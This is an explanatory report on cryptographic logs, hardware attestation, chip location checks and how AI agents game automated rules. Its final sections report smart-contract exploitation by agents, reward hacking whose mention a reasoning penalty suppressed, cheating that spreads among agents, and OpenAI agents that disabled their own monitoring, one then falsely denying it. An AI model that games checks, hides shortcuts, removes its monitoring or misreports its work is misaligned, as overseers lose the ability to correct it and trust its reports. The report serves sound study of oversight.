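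iSPIRT replied in September 2025 that AI Chain is separate from the consent system and needs only metadata. Each service would know a user by a different code, so companies could not easily combine their records, and Aadhaar already uses revocable codes in a similar way. This answers Matthan's technical objection, because AI Chain does not require consent managers to do anything they can't do.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. In a small clinic, the time of a prediction may be enough to identify the patient. iSPIRT also wants to link people's IDs to their data and consent artefacts, and an append-only log cannot delete an entry when someone asks for erasure. The usual solution is to log only a hash and store the data elsewhere, where the company can delete it. But anyone can find the phone number behind a hash by trying all ten billion ten-digit numbers, so the designers would have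 to mix a random number into each hash and delete that number along with the data.

In a second reply, iSPIRT accepted that techno-legal tools may not be suited to assigning liability on their own, but said that detailed traces would help courts and auditors reconstruct what happened. Suppose the clinic's model classes a patient as low-risk and the patient relapses. The start-up blames the clinic for using an outdated version, but the receipt shows that the clinic used the current one. The court must still decide whether the start-up tested the model properly, whether the hospital supplied wrong diagnoses and whether the doctor should have ignored the prediction.

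The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, since neither now expects a log to decide a case. AI Chain would be most useful where several companies blame one another and the facts are in dispute. iSPIRT does not estimate how often AI disputes depend on who did what, so it is hard to tell whether the benefit would justify recording every prediction.

### What a log proves

Whether a log can serve as evidence depends on four properties, and cryptography contributes much more to some of them than to others.

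| The entries are | What cryptography supplies | What certificates also rely on | What AI records would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nearly everything, through hashes and consistency proofs | Browsers and monitors that compare roots | Someone outside the company to hold the roots |
| Complete | Proof that nobody removed an entry, but not that every event became one | Browsers that reject unlogged certificates | Someone who refuses unlogged AI output |
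| True | Proof of who signed an entry | Very little, because the certificate itself is the entry | Honest and accurate logging software |
| Read by someone | Nothing | Website owners who know what they ordered | Auditors, regulators or the people affected |

Engineers know how to keep AI records unaltered, and several groups are working on ways to do so. *SPICE-INFERENCE-CHAIN* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, would have AI systems pass along only a Merkle root while an external registry holds the full record for auditors. A company could not then alter its past records without contradicting roots that others had already received.

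A bigger problem is that the log may be incomplete. An unlogged certificate is nearly useless because browsers reject it, but a doctor can read a prediction whether or not a receipt exists. iSPIRT has written that AI Chain would make accountability unavoidable because every use of a model generates a log entry, but it accepts in its description of the design that anyone outside the chain can ignore it. A clinic with its own copy of the model could run it without creating any receipts, and an AI agent with access to the logging software may be able to switch it off.

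Some institutions could require proof of logging, as browsers do, but only for what passes through their own systems. A hospital's records system could refuse to file a prediction that came without a receipt, and a payment network could reject an AI agent's purchase that lacked one.

A certificate log contains the same object that the browser checks, so the question of whether an entry is true hardly arises. An AI receipt describes something that happened outside the log. If the operator runs a cheaper version 3 and its software writes "version 4", the signature is still valid and the Merkle tree preserves the false statement. *Inference Receipts*, a design from the company Invariant Systems, ties each output to the model and settings that supposedly produced it. The design adds little overhead because it assumes that the issuer is honest. Attestation from the processor could support the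 claim about which model ran, with more overhead, but nothing in the chain would show that the prediction was medically sound.

Somebody also has to read the log. At 12,000 queries a day, the chatbot that Paul and Nandy tested would produce about 2.2 million entries in six months. Proving that any one of them is in a Merkle tree takes 22 hashes, or 704 bytes. But the company's staff were reviewing only a tiny sample of the chatbot's answers, and faster proofs would not have helped them read more.

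The AI Act's six-month minimum may also be too short. If the certificate logs had kept entries for only six months, six of Fina's twelve certificates would have disappeared before anyone posted about them.

The likely victim of a wrongly issued certificate can read the certificate log and knows what to look for. Google, for example, can check the log for google.com certificates that it did not order. But a job applicant rejected by an AI system cannot search the employer's log, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 give the applicant no right to see it. The employer could send a signed receipt with the rejection, much as a certificate log gives a website a signed timestamp. The applicant could not judge the decision from the receipt, but could later demand proof that the entry was still in the log, and a regulator or court could then ask to see the rest.

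## Cryptographic attestation of AI servers and chips

An employer can sign a false receipt about which version of an AI system rejected a job applicant. Remote attestation makes this harder because the processor signs the statement with a key the employer does not have. Apple uses attestation to protect requests to its AI servers, and researchers have tried it for safety tests of AI models. American lawmakers want exported AI chips to have location verification, which could use the same hardware keys.

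### From the hardware key to the approved list

In the loan example, a bank used attestation to check a single scoring program. Modern protected environments hold a whole operating system as well, and anyone who controlled that could read what an honest program was doing. The check therefore has to cover everything that loads:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip, designed so that nobody can copy it out, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
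2. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hashes into one value, called the measurement.
3. The environment generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement, the fresh public key and a random number that the verifier has just sent.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and looks for the measurement on its list of approved software. If both checks succeed, it encrypts its data with the fresh public key.

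In a common version of the second step, each hash builds on the one before. If the firmware (the built-in software that starts a machine) is F, the operating system is O, the program is P and H is the hash function, the hardware computes

m₁ = H(0, H(F)), m₂ = H(m₁, H(O)), m₃ = H(m₂, H(P))

and reports m₃. Changing F, O, P or their order changes m₃. A malicious operating system can't hide the fact that it loaded, because it would have to find an input that brings the hash back to an approved value.

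Without the fresh keys, an operator could send the bank a genuine report from a protected machine but direct the bank's data to an ordinary server. Because the signed report contains the public key, only the environment that produced the report can decrypt what the bank sends.

Every software update produces a new measurement, so somebody has to maintain the list of approved measurements. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) notes that verifiers can also stop accepting a version once researchers find a vulnerability in it. The list is then itself a coded rule, and removing an entry immediately shuts out every machine still running that version.

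A valid attestation report shows only which software a genuine chip loaded, not that the software is lawful or safe, or that its input data is accurate. A server running the unlawful income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme could have produced valid attestations. Even the claim about the software depends on the chip keeping its key secret, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken the protections of the major trusted execution environments. Attestation is therefore much less reliable when the person holding the machine wants to evade the rule.

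### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to servers. A conventional cloud company can promise not to keep such requests, but its customers cannot check, and an engineer dealing with an outage may copy some by accident. The design that Apple introduced in 2024, set out in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, makes the phone check the server before sending anything:

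1. Apple enters the measurement of each software release in a public append-only log.
2. The phone receives the details of a small group of servers.
3. It encrypts the request so that only servers whose attested measurement matches a release in the log can decrypt it.
4. A separate company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. The server answers and deletes the request.

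This is a blocking rule that works much like the browsers' rule on certificates. The customer's own device enforces it, so a server running unlogged software receives no data it can read.

The log does not guarantee that anyone has examined the software. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. Until then, outsiders may have only a hash, which does not reveal what the program does. Apple could in principle run software that copied people's requests for several weeks, but this would leave permanent evidence. Researchers would either find the copying in the published software or notice that Apple had never published software matching the hash.

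Apple left out the remote login tools that engineers normally use in emergencies, so nobody can override the system. The harm is modest because a user whose request fails can try again or do without, but the same choice would be reckless for a hospital's patient records. Police who serve a warrant on Apple should get no old requests, since the servers keep none. A court might order Apple to alter the software, but phones would not send data to the altered version until Apple had logged it.

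Apple assumes that some attackers will get physical access to a server. It photographs components at high resolution before sealing each machine, and an outside observer monitors the checks when machines reach the data centre. Apple also limits how much data an attacker could get from one compromised server. If there were 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 10 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1 per cent of requests. The attacker could not choose whose requests these were, because the system that selects the servers has no information identifying the user.

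In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, relying on hardware it had not made. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of protection, from Nvidia's graphics chips, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak users' data if compromised must have attestation that traces back to at least two independent manufacturers, so an attacker would have to defeat more than one. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so early requests may have had less protection than later ones.

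### Testing a model without seeing it

AI developers rarely give outsiders a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a leaked copy could not be recalled. Auditors have something to hide too, since a developer who saw the test questions could train the model to answer them. Schnabl and colleagues propose an "attestable audit", which keeps both secrets:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on a testing program and a set of questions.
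2. A trusted execution environment starts up and attests to its software.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The environment runs the test and releases only the overall result.
5. It signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a log.
6. When a customer uses the model later, another protected environment checks the model's hash and signs each answer together with the test result.

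The sixth step would help the rejected job applicant, whose receipt could show which model made the decision and how that model had scored. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court after an accident. The record would establish which model was driving, but the court would still have to decide whether the test had been good enough.

They built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with public weights, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The protected environment ran on ordinary processors with little memory, so they had to compress the model. The table compares the prototype with the same compressed model on an unprotected processor and with the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. A token is a word or part of a word.

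| | Protected processor | Unprotected processor | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but by their prices, that ratio is for the unprotected processor ($2.61 to $0.12). Protection slightly more than doubles the cost, so the complete prototype costs about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. At these rates, a test using a million tokens would cost $58 instead of $1.20. The added cost would be negligible for an AI company, but the test would take more than six days instead of under an hour and a half.

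Speed is probably a temporary problem. Schnabl and colleagues thought a version on protected graphics chips could have as little as fivefold overhead, and Apple now serves the public from such chips. Compression is a harder problem because the design lets a developer test the compressed model and sell the full one. The environment can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. Their rates of toxic answers differed by only one in 500, but their general knowledge scores differed by over seven percentage points, partly because the graphics chip could also take in longer texts. A regulator relying on the result would do better to require tests of the version that customers use.

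Keeping the questions secret also prevents the public from judging them. An easy test yields as valid a signature as a hard one, so the audit can be no more rigorous than the questions the regulator approves in the first step.

All parties must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype is Amazon. They could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' hardware and let each customer decide which result to believe, but each extra copy of the model increases the risk of a leak. If each of three manufacturers' protections had an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken, the chance that all three results were unreliable would be only one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one environment exposed the model would be 14 per cent.

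### Where an exported chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips in a permitted country and moving them to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting such smuggling.

One mechanism is a timed message. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its hardware key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so

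greatest possible distance = 300,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

and a reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower, so the chip is usually closer than that, but a cautious verifier allows for a faster radio link.

| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
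| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | 1,200 km |

Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away. A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling, because a busy network in Singapore could also cause it. Servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location, because it must be within the distance allowed by each server's reply time.

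The signature stops a smuggler from leaving a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. This works only while the key stays in the chip, and the smuggler has the chip for years. Grimmelmann's comparison of stock exchanges with copy protection applies because Apple has good reason to want its attestations to be sound, while a smuggler gains from breaking the check. A smuggler may also keep the chip offline. The server then gets no reply, and somebody has to find out whether the chip is in China, broken or still in its box.

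The bill would allow such inspections. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply: inspections, written assurances from companies and timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Under that version, the department could choose inspections alone, which need only be "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows the date can move the evidence beforehand. The objection is sound, and making the visits random would be a cheap improvement.

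The bill was not yet law in mid-November. Negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Rehman expected the final text in December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

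The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Even so, his account is easier to believe than the association's because the physics is simple and chips already sign attestations. It is harder to make the check withstand an owner determined to defeat it.

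In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. It helps an honest company track its chips, but it is unlikely to catch a customer who smuggles them as long as customers run the software themselves. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling.

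Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it can connect. Unlike a timed message, which only records a chip's location, this check would block the chip's use if the licence could not be verified. A hospital abroad could lose its AI system because a licence server failed or its government had a dispute with the US, so the law would have to specify who could grant an override and how quickly.

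Chinese officials have already raised this fear. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors (hidden ways to access or control it). Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A location check does not require a backdoor, since a chip can sign a random number without letting anyone see its data or switch it off. But a buyer who cannot inspect the firmware cannot confirm that it does only this. Publishing the firmware and logging its measurements, as Apple does with its server software, would give the buyer something to examine.

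### If someone can forge the signatures

On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they can't be fixed by correcting a programming error. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, also reads the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

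The companies have not named the vulnerable algorithms or published their methods. They recommend switching to NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and do not have these weaknesses. Those standards cover key exchange and digital signatures, so the vulnerable algorithms probably include some now used for these purposes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the keys in any particular chip are at risk.

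If the signatures used for attestation became forgeable, an attacker could invent a chip, certify it in the manufacturer's name and sign reports from it. The bank in the loan example would send its statements to an ordinary computer because every check would pass. Consent artefacts and replies from exported chips could be faked in the same way. A forged manufacturer's signature would work at every verifier that trusts the manufacturer, whereas a forged paper permit usually gains one benefit at a time and a clerk may notice it.

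Old records would be safer than new ones if they were in an append-only log and outsiders had saved its roots. Nobody could insert a record forged in 2028 into a tree whose root a regulator had saved in 2026, because the tree depends on hashes. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards is built from hash functions, so the assurance that the standards are unaffected suggests that good hash functions are unaffected too. The log's operator could sign the current root with a new algorithm and keep using the log.

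Replacing the algorithms in working systems is harder. Schnabl and colleagues used conventional cryptography in their prototype and note that a real version could use post-quantum methods. They could change their own software, but Amazon would have to change the signature on the attestation. Apple's 2024 design uses RSA, an older public-key method, to authorise requests anonymously. Someone who broke it might be able to use the service without permission, but could not read other people's requests, which are protected by different keys. Phones and servers can get a new algorithm in an update, but a chip may have a factory key that works with only one algorithm and permanent start-up code that accepts only firmware signed with that algorithm. The owner would then need a new chip.

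The new algorithms may fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack in July 2026 that substantially weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing replacement algorithms and can drop the weak ones. His argument is much less reassuring for chips whose algorithm is fixed at the factory than for systems that can change algorithms again later.

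During a changeover between signature schemes, a verifier can require every report to carry valid signatures from both the old scheme and the new one, so a forger has to break both. If the verifier accepts either signature, a forger only has to break the weaker scheme. The switch is therefore complete only when verifiers stop accepting the old signature alone, which also shuts out honest owners whose machines cannot produce the new one.

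Legislators can make this easier by requiring a currently approved algorithm without naming one. The March text of the Chip Security Act less helpfully calls for techniques "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", presumably to stop officials from demanding technology that does not exist. Read literally, the phrase makes the standard for a chip's security whatever was suitable when the Act passed, even though the department has a year to act and a signature scheme could become unsafe in that time.

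Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had originally planned. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle also support a faster migration (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). Their support matters because several of them make the hardware or run the servers that attestation depends on.

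### Who controls the keys and the lists

The holder of a manufacturer's root key, the private key that certifies all its chips, decides which machines count as genuine, and whoever maintains the list of approved software decides what may run on them. Either can change a coded rule without amending the statute behind it.

| System | Who certifies the hardware | Who approves the software or test |
|---|---|---|
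| Private Cloud Compute, Apple's data centres | Apple | Apple |
| Private Cloud Compute, Google's data centres | At least two independent manufacturers for sensitive parts | Apple |
| Attestable audit prototype | Amazon | The auditor and the regulator |
| Location checks on exported chips | Probably the chip's maker | The Commerce Department would choose the type of check |

Apple says it "retains complete control" over the software, wherever the servers are, and its devices trust only software it has approved. This is reasonable as long as the rule is Apple's own promise to its customers, and publishing the software exposes the company to criticism if it breaks that promise. A government that used the same arrangement to enforce a privacy law would let one company write the rule, approve the programs that comply with it and exclude rivals' programs.

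Splitting these powers helps. Apple uses two manufacturers, so neither can vouch for a sensitive component alone, and in India's clean rooms the keys stay with Samyog, not with the bank or its partner. A public authority could go further by publishing its approved list with reasons and, except in an emergency, giving a company a hearing before removing its software from the list.

A regulator would still have few manufacturers to choose from. Replacing a data centre's chips costs far more than replacing a website's certificate, so the regulator would hesitate to remove a large manufacturer from the list.

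The companies that certify the hardware in the table are also all American and subject to orders from the American government. Chinese officials therefore had reason to question Nvidia even if its chips contained no backdoor. India also depends on these companies. An Indian hospital that followed iSPIRT's demonstration, which runs on Microsoft's cloud, would protect its patients' records with hardware keys that no Indian authority controls.

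## AI agents and the gaming of automated rules

Attestation can show that a server runs the approved program, but the program may still allow actions that defeat the purpose of its rule. For example, a lender looking for insurance customers can get through the gateway every time by entering the code for loan assessment. A person had to think of that workaround. Most people who get an error message give up after one or two more tries, but an AI agent can keep trying for as long as its owner pays for the computing.

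### Ten tries and ten thousand

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the actions open to a company would pass a check while defeating its purpose. If the company picks actions at random, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The table shows the result for several values of n, and for a check after an engineer has removed 90% of its flaws.

| Tries | 0.1% of actions defeat the rule | 0.01% of actions defeat the rule |
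|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 63% |

Both checks are fairly safe against someone who tries ten times. Over 10,000 tries, the original check is almost certain to fail at least once, and the improved one will probably fail too.

The formula assumes that every try has the same small chance of success, regardless of earlier tries, but real tries don't work that way. An agent that keeps rewording one bad idea is less likely to succeed in 10,000 tries than the table suggests, while an agent that learns from each rejection may need far fewer tries.

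The formula also leaves out the consequences of failed tries, which matter more to a regulator. If each failed try had a 1 per cent chance of alerting an inspector who then stopped the search, the company's chance of succeeding first would be about 9 per cent, however many tries it could make. Agents are therefore most likely to get past a check when they can practise on it many times in private.

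### Volkswagen's emissions software

People gamed automated tests long before AI agents existed. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test, a laboratory test that ran a car on rollers through a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

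The laboratory's instruments worked correctly, and more accurate ones would have made no difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing the cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering other explanations before it admitted the truth. The affair has cost the company more than 30 billion euros, and American courts sent two employees to prison.

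Volkswagen's engineers knew they were building software to cheat emissions tests, so prosecutors had emails to use as evidence and people to charge. An AI agent told to improve fuel economy and keep passing the emissions test might arrive at similar software by trial and error, even if no one had asked it to cheat.

### The DAO and its unwritten override

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger kept by many computers. It holds money and moves it by fixed rules, and nobody approves the individual payments. Smart contracts are therefore a good place to see what happens when no person reviews how a coded rule is applied and anyone who can game it stands to gain a large reward.

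The best-known failure was that of The DAO, an investment fund that raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in spring 2016. Investors were to vote on projects, and the fund's code would pay out accordingly. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of it. On 17 June somebody used a flaw in the code to withdraw about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawal was legitimate because the code allowed it. This was a decent argument on a strict reading of the terms, but most investors thought they had been robbed.

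The fund's rules kept the withdrawn ether locked for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software, which moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. On 20 July most of the computers on the network adopted the new version. A minority refused on principle and kept running the old ledger as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker's withdrawal remains valid.

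Ethereum's rules could be overridden by anyone who could persuade most of the network's operators to install an update. No document had named these people, set out the grounds on which they could act or promised anyone a hearing. An override without rules tends to serve the victims who matter to the people who control it. The DAO had held roughly a seventh of all ether, so many of the network's users had a reason to want the money back. When an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer in November 2025, Ethereum did not rewrite its ledger as it had after the DAO theft. The Balancer loss was larger in dollars but a tiny share of the currency.

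### How well AI agents exploit smart contracts

In December 2025 Anthropic published a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues measuring how much AI agents could steal from smart contracts. They worked only on simulated blockchains and took no real money. They gave ten AI models each of 405 contracts that human attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. At least one model succeeded on 207 of them.

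The models' training data may have included accounts of the older thefts, so contracts that attackers robbed after that data ended are a better test. Three recent models together exploited 19 of 34 such contracts, taking up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of that sum, so it is a poor guide to how much a typical contract would lose.

Xiao and colleagues also ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, leaving a profit of $218 that an extra eight cents per run would have eliminated.

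The search succeeded on only about one contract in 1,400, but it still paid for itself. A thief doesn't need to defeat any particular contract, only to find a flaw in one of several thousand. The flaws were also real. Four days after the models found one of them, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. The researchers had found no way to contact the developer.

Later results mostly point in the same direction. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a test built on 117 known vulnerabilities, which agents must find, repair or exploit. A month later *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reported that the best agent scored 61.1 per cent on the test's exploitation tasks, but that none of five agents produced a profitable exploit when given six hours for each of 22 real incidents. The agents spent most of the time reading code, often gave up after repeated failures,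 and did not work out how the real contracts depended on other contracts.

That was good evidence against reading too much into curated tests, but newer results soon undercut it. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 12 contracts whose losses came to light after the start of the year, too late to be in its training data. It exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, about 75 per cent more than the next best model. The sample is small and the model had eight attempts at each contract, but a perfect score is hard to reconcile with the view that AI agents cannot exploit real contracts. By August, *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) described attacks aided by language models as beginning to appear in practice.

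Agents can also repair contracts, so the balance between attack and defence matters more than either score. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compared the two using 541 real incidents. The best setup scored 43.7 per cent on exploiting contracts, at an average cost of $2.39 per case, and 23.4 per cent on repairing them. The comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because a repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, whereas a thief needs only one way in. Anybody who maintains a coded rule faces the same disadvantage.

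### How far this carries over to regulatory checks

Smart contracts are about as easy to search for exploitable flaws as any coded rule could be. Anyone can read the program, copy the blockchain onto a private computer and try thousands of attacks there without leaving a trace. An attack that works on the real contract brings in money immediately, and often nobody can identify the attacker. Most regulatory checks lack some of these features.

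| | Smart contract | Loan gateway | Compliance tests a company runs on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the searcher read the rule's code? | Usually | Only if the operator publishes it | Yes |
| Can the searcher practise in private? | Yes | Not on the real gateway | Yes |
| Who sees the failed tries? | Nobody | The operator | The company |
| Is the searcher identifiable? | Often not | Yes, as a registered lender | Yes |

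If a lender sent the gateway 10,000 unusual requests, they would stand out in the operator's log, and the operator would know which lender to contact. Judging the danger to systems with identified users by the money at stake in smart contracts would therefore overstate it.

A scheme such as Governance-as-Code is worrying because the company holds both its AI system and the tests. An AI agent could adjust the system overnight until it passed every test, and the assessor would see only the final version. The assessor could identify the company but would have no failure to ask it about, because the record would show that the system had passed.

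Keeping a rule secret can make it harder to game, but Robodebt showed how hidden calculations can harm people. Public code also lets honest reviewers, not only thieves, find faults. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* accepts this even for smart contracts, and argues for a defence that keeps the source code public and allows auditors to do their work. A regulator can usually do better by limiting how much agents can practise against a rule in private than by hiding the rule.

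### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

AI developers' own automated checks provide a second body of evidence. In one common kind of training, a program scores a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of whatever scores well. It may then learn shortcuts, known as reward hacks, that earn a high score without doing the task. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it partly to detect such shortcuts.

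*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the course of training, while talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

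Anyone who measured progress by the reasoning alone would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its reasoning at the end, so reading that reasoning remained useful, though much less reliable. A regulator's fine also does not retrain a model the way a training penalty does.

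The finding matters for what regulators choose to penalise. If a regulator fined companies for each incident in their own logs, it would be penalising disclosure and giving companies a reason to log less. The effect could also reach models directly if a developer used a regulator's automated check as a training score. The developer would be doing deliberately what Google did by accident, and the resulting model might pass the check for the wrong reasons.

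### How cheating spreads among agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work, but the search argument treats each try as separate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested what happens when one team member cheats. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running the same OpenAI model.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that failed every correct solution. The instructions told the agents not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Agents that cheated produced work that passed, while honest agents could only submit correct work that failed or report the fault.

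| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| In networks of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In networks of 256, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

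If companies' agents share code or notes, the first successful trick matters far more than its 0.1 per cent chance would imply, because later attempts can build on it and are no longer random. Even without sharing, thousands of copies of one popular model may well find the same flaw at about the same time.

Agents seem to have treated the system's acceptance as permission. Simply telling lone agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, and agents often cited acceptance in their reasoning. A regulator that automatically approves a doubtful filing may send a similar signal to other companies, whose human lawyers also pay attention to past approvals.

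The experiments are weaker evidence about how often agents would game rules in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem that no honest agent could pass. Few regulatory tests are impossible to pass honestly. When one is, because an engineer mistranslated the law or the facts have changed, the experiments suggest that applying it rigidly will lead agents to game it. The cheating also didn't always persist. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, against 32 per cent of the others, but the gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

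Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that the test would accept in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Capable models evidently don't have to game tests. A regulator could make use of such honesty by giving agents, and the companies that run them, somewhere to report faulty tests.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Google's and Vaid's results come from training and experiments, but in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents from its own everyday work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent carrying out a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team because it applied an instruction not to send messages that had been given for an earlier, different task. On 6 October the company discovered that another agent, assigned to move a program,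 had removed the program's monitoring to make the program match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitoring.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off. In both main incidents, the agent considered whether to preserve the safeguard, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

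The two incidents show that an agent with permission to edit software may edit the part that monitors it, even for a reason as ordinary as tidying up. Neither incident involved a regulator's check, and the rate of such incidents cannot be estimated without a count of the tasks that went normally. Nothing in the reports suggests that either agent was trying to get away with something else while the monitoring was off. But the motive hardly matters to a regulator that relies on a company's logs, because the entries are missing either way.

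The false denial is the more serious problem. An inspector who found a gap in the log would ask the operator, who might ask the agent, and the agent's answer would be very unreliable.

### Hidden tests and audits of outcomes

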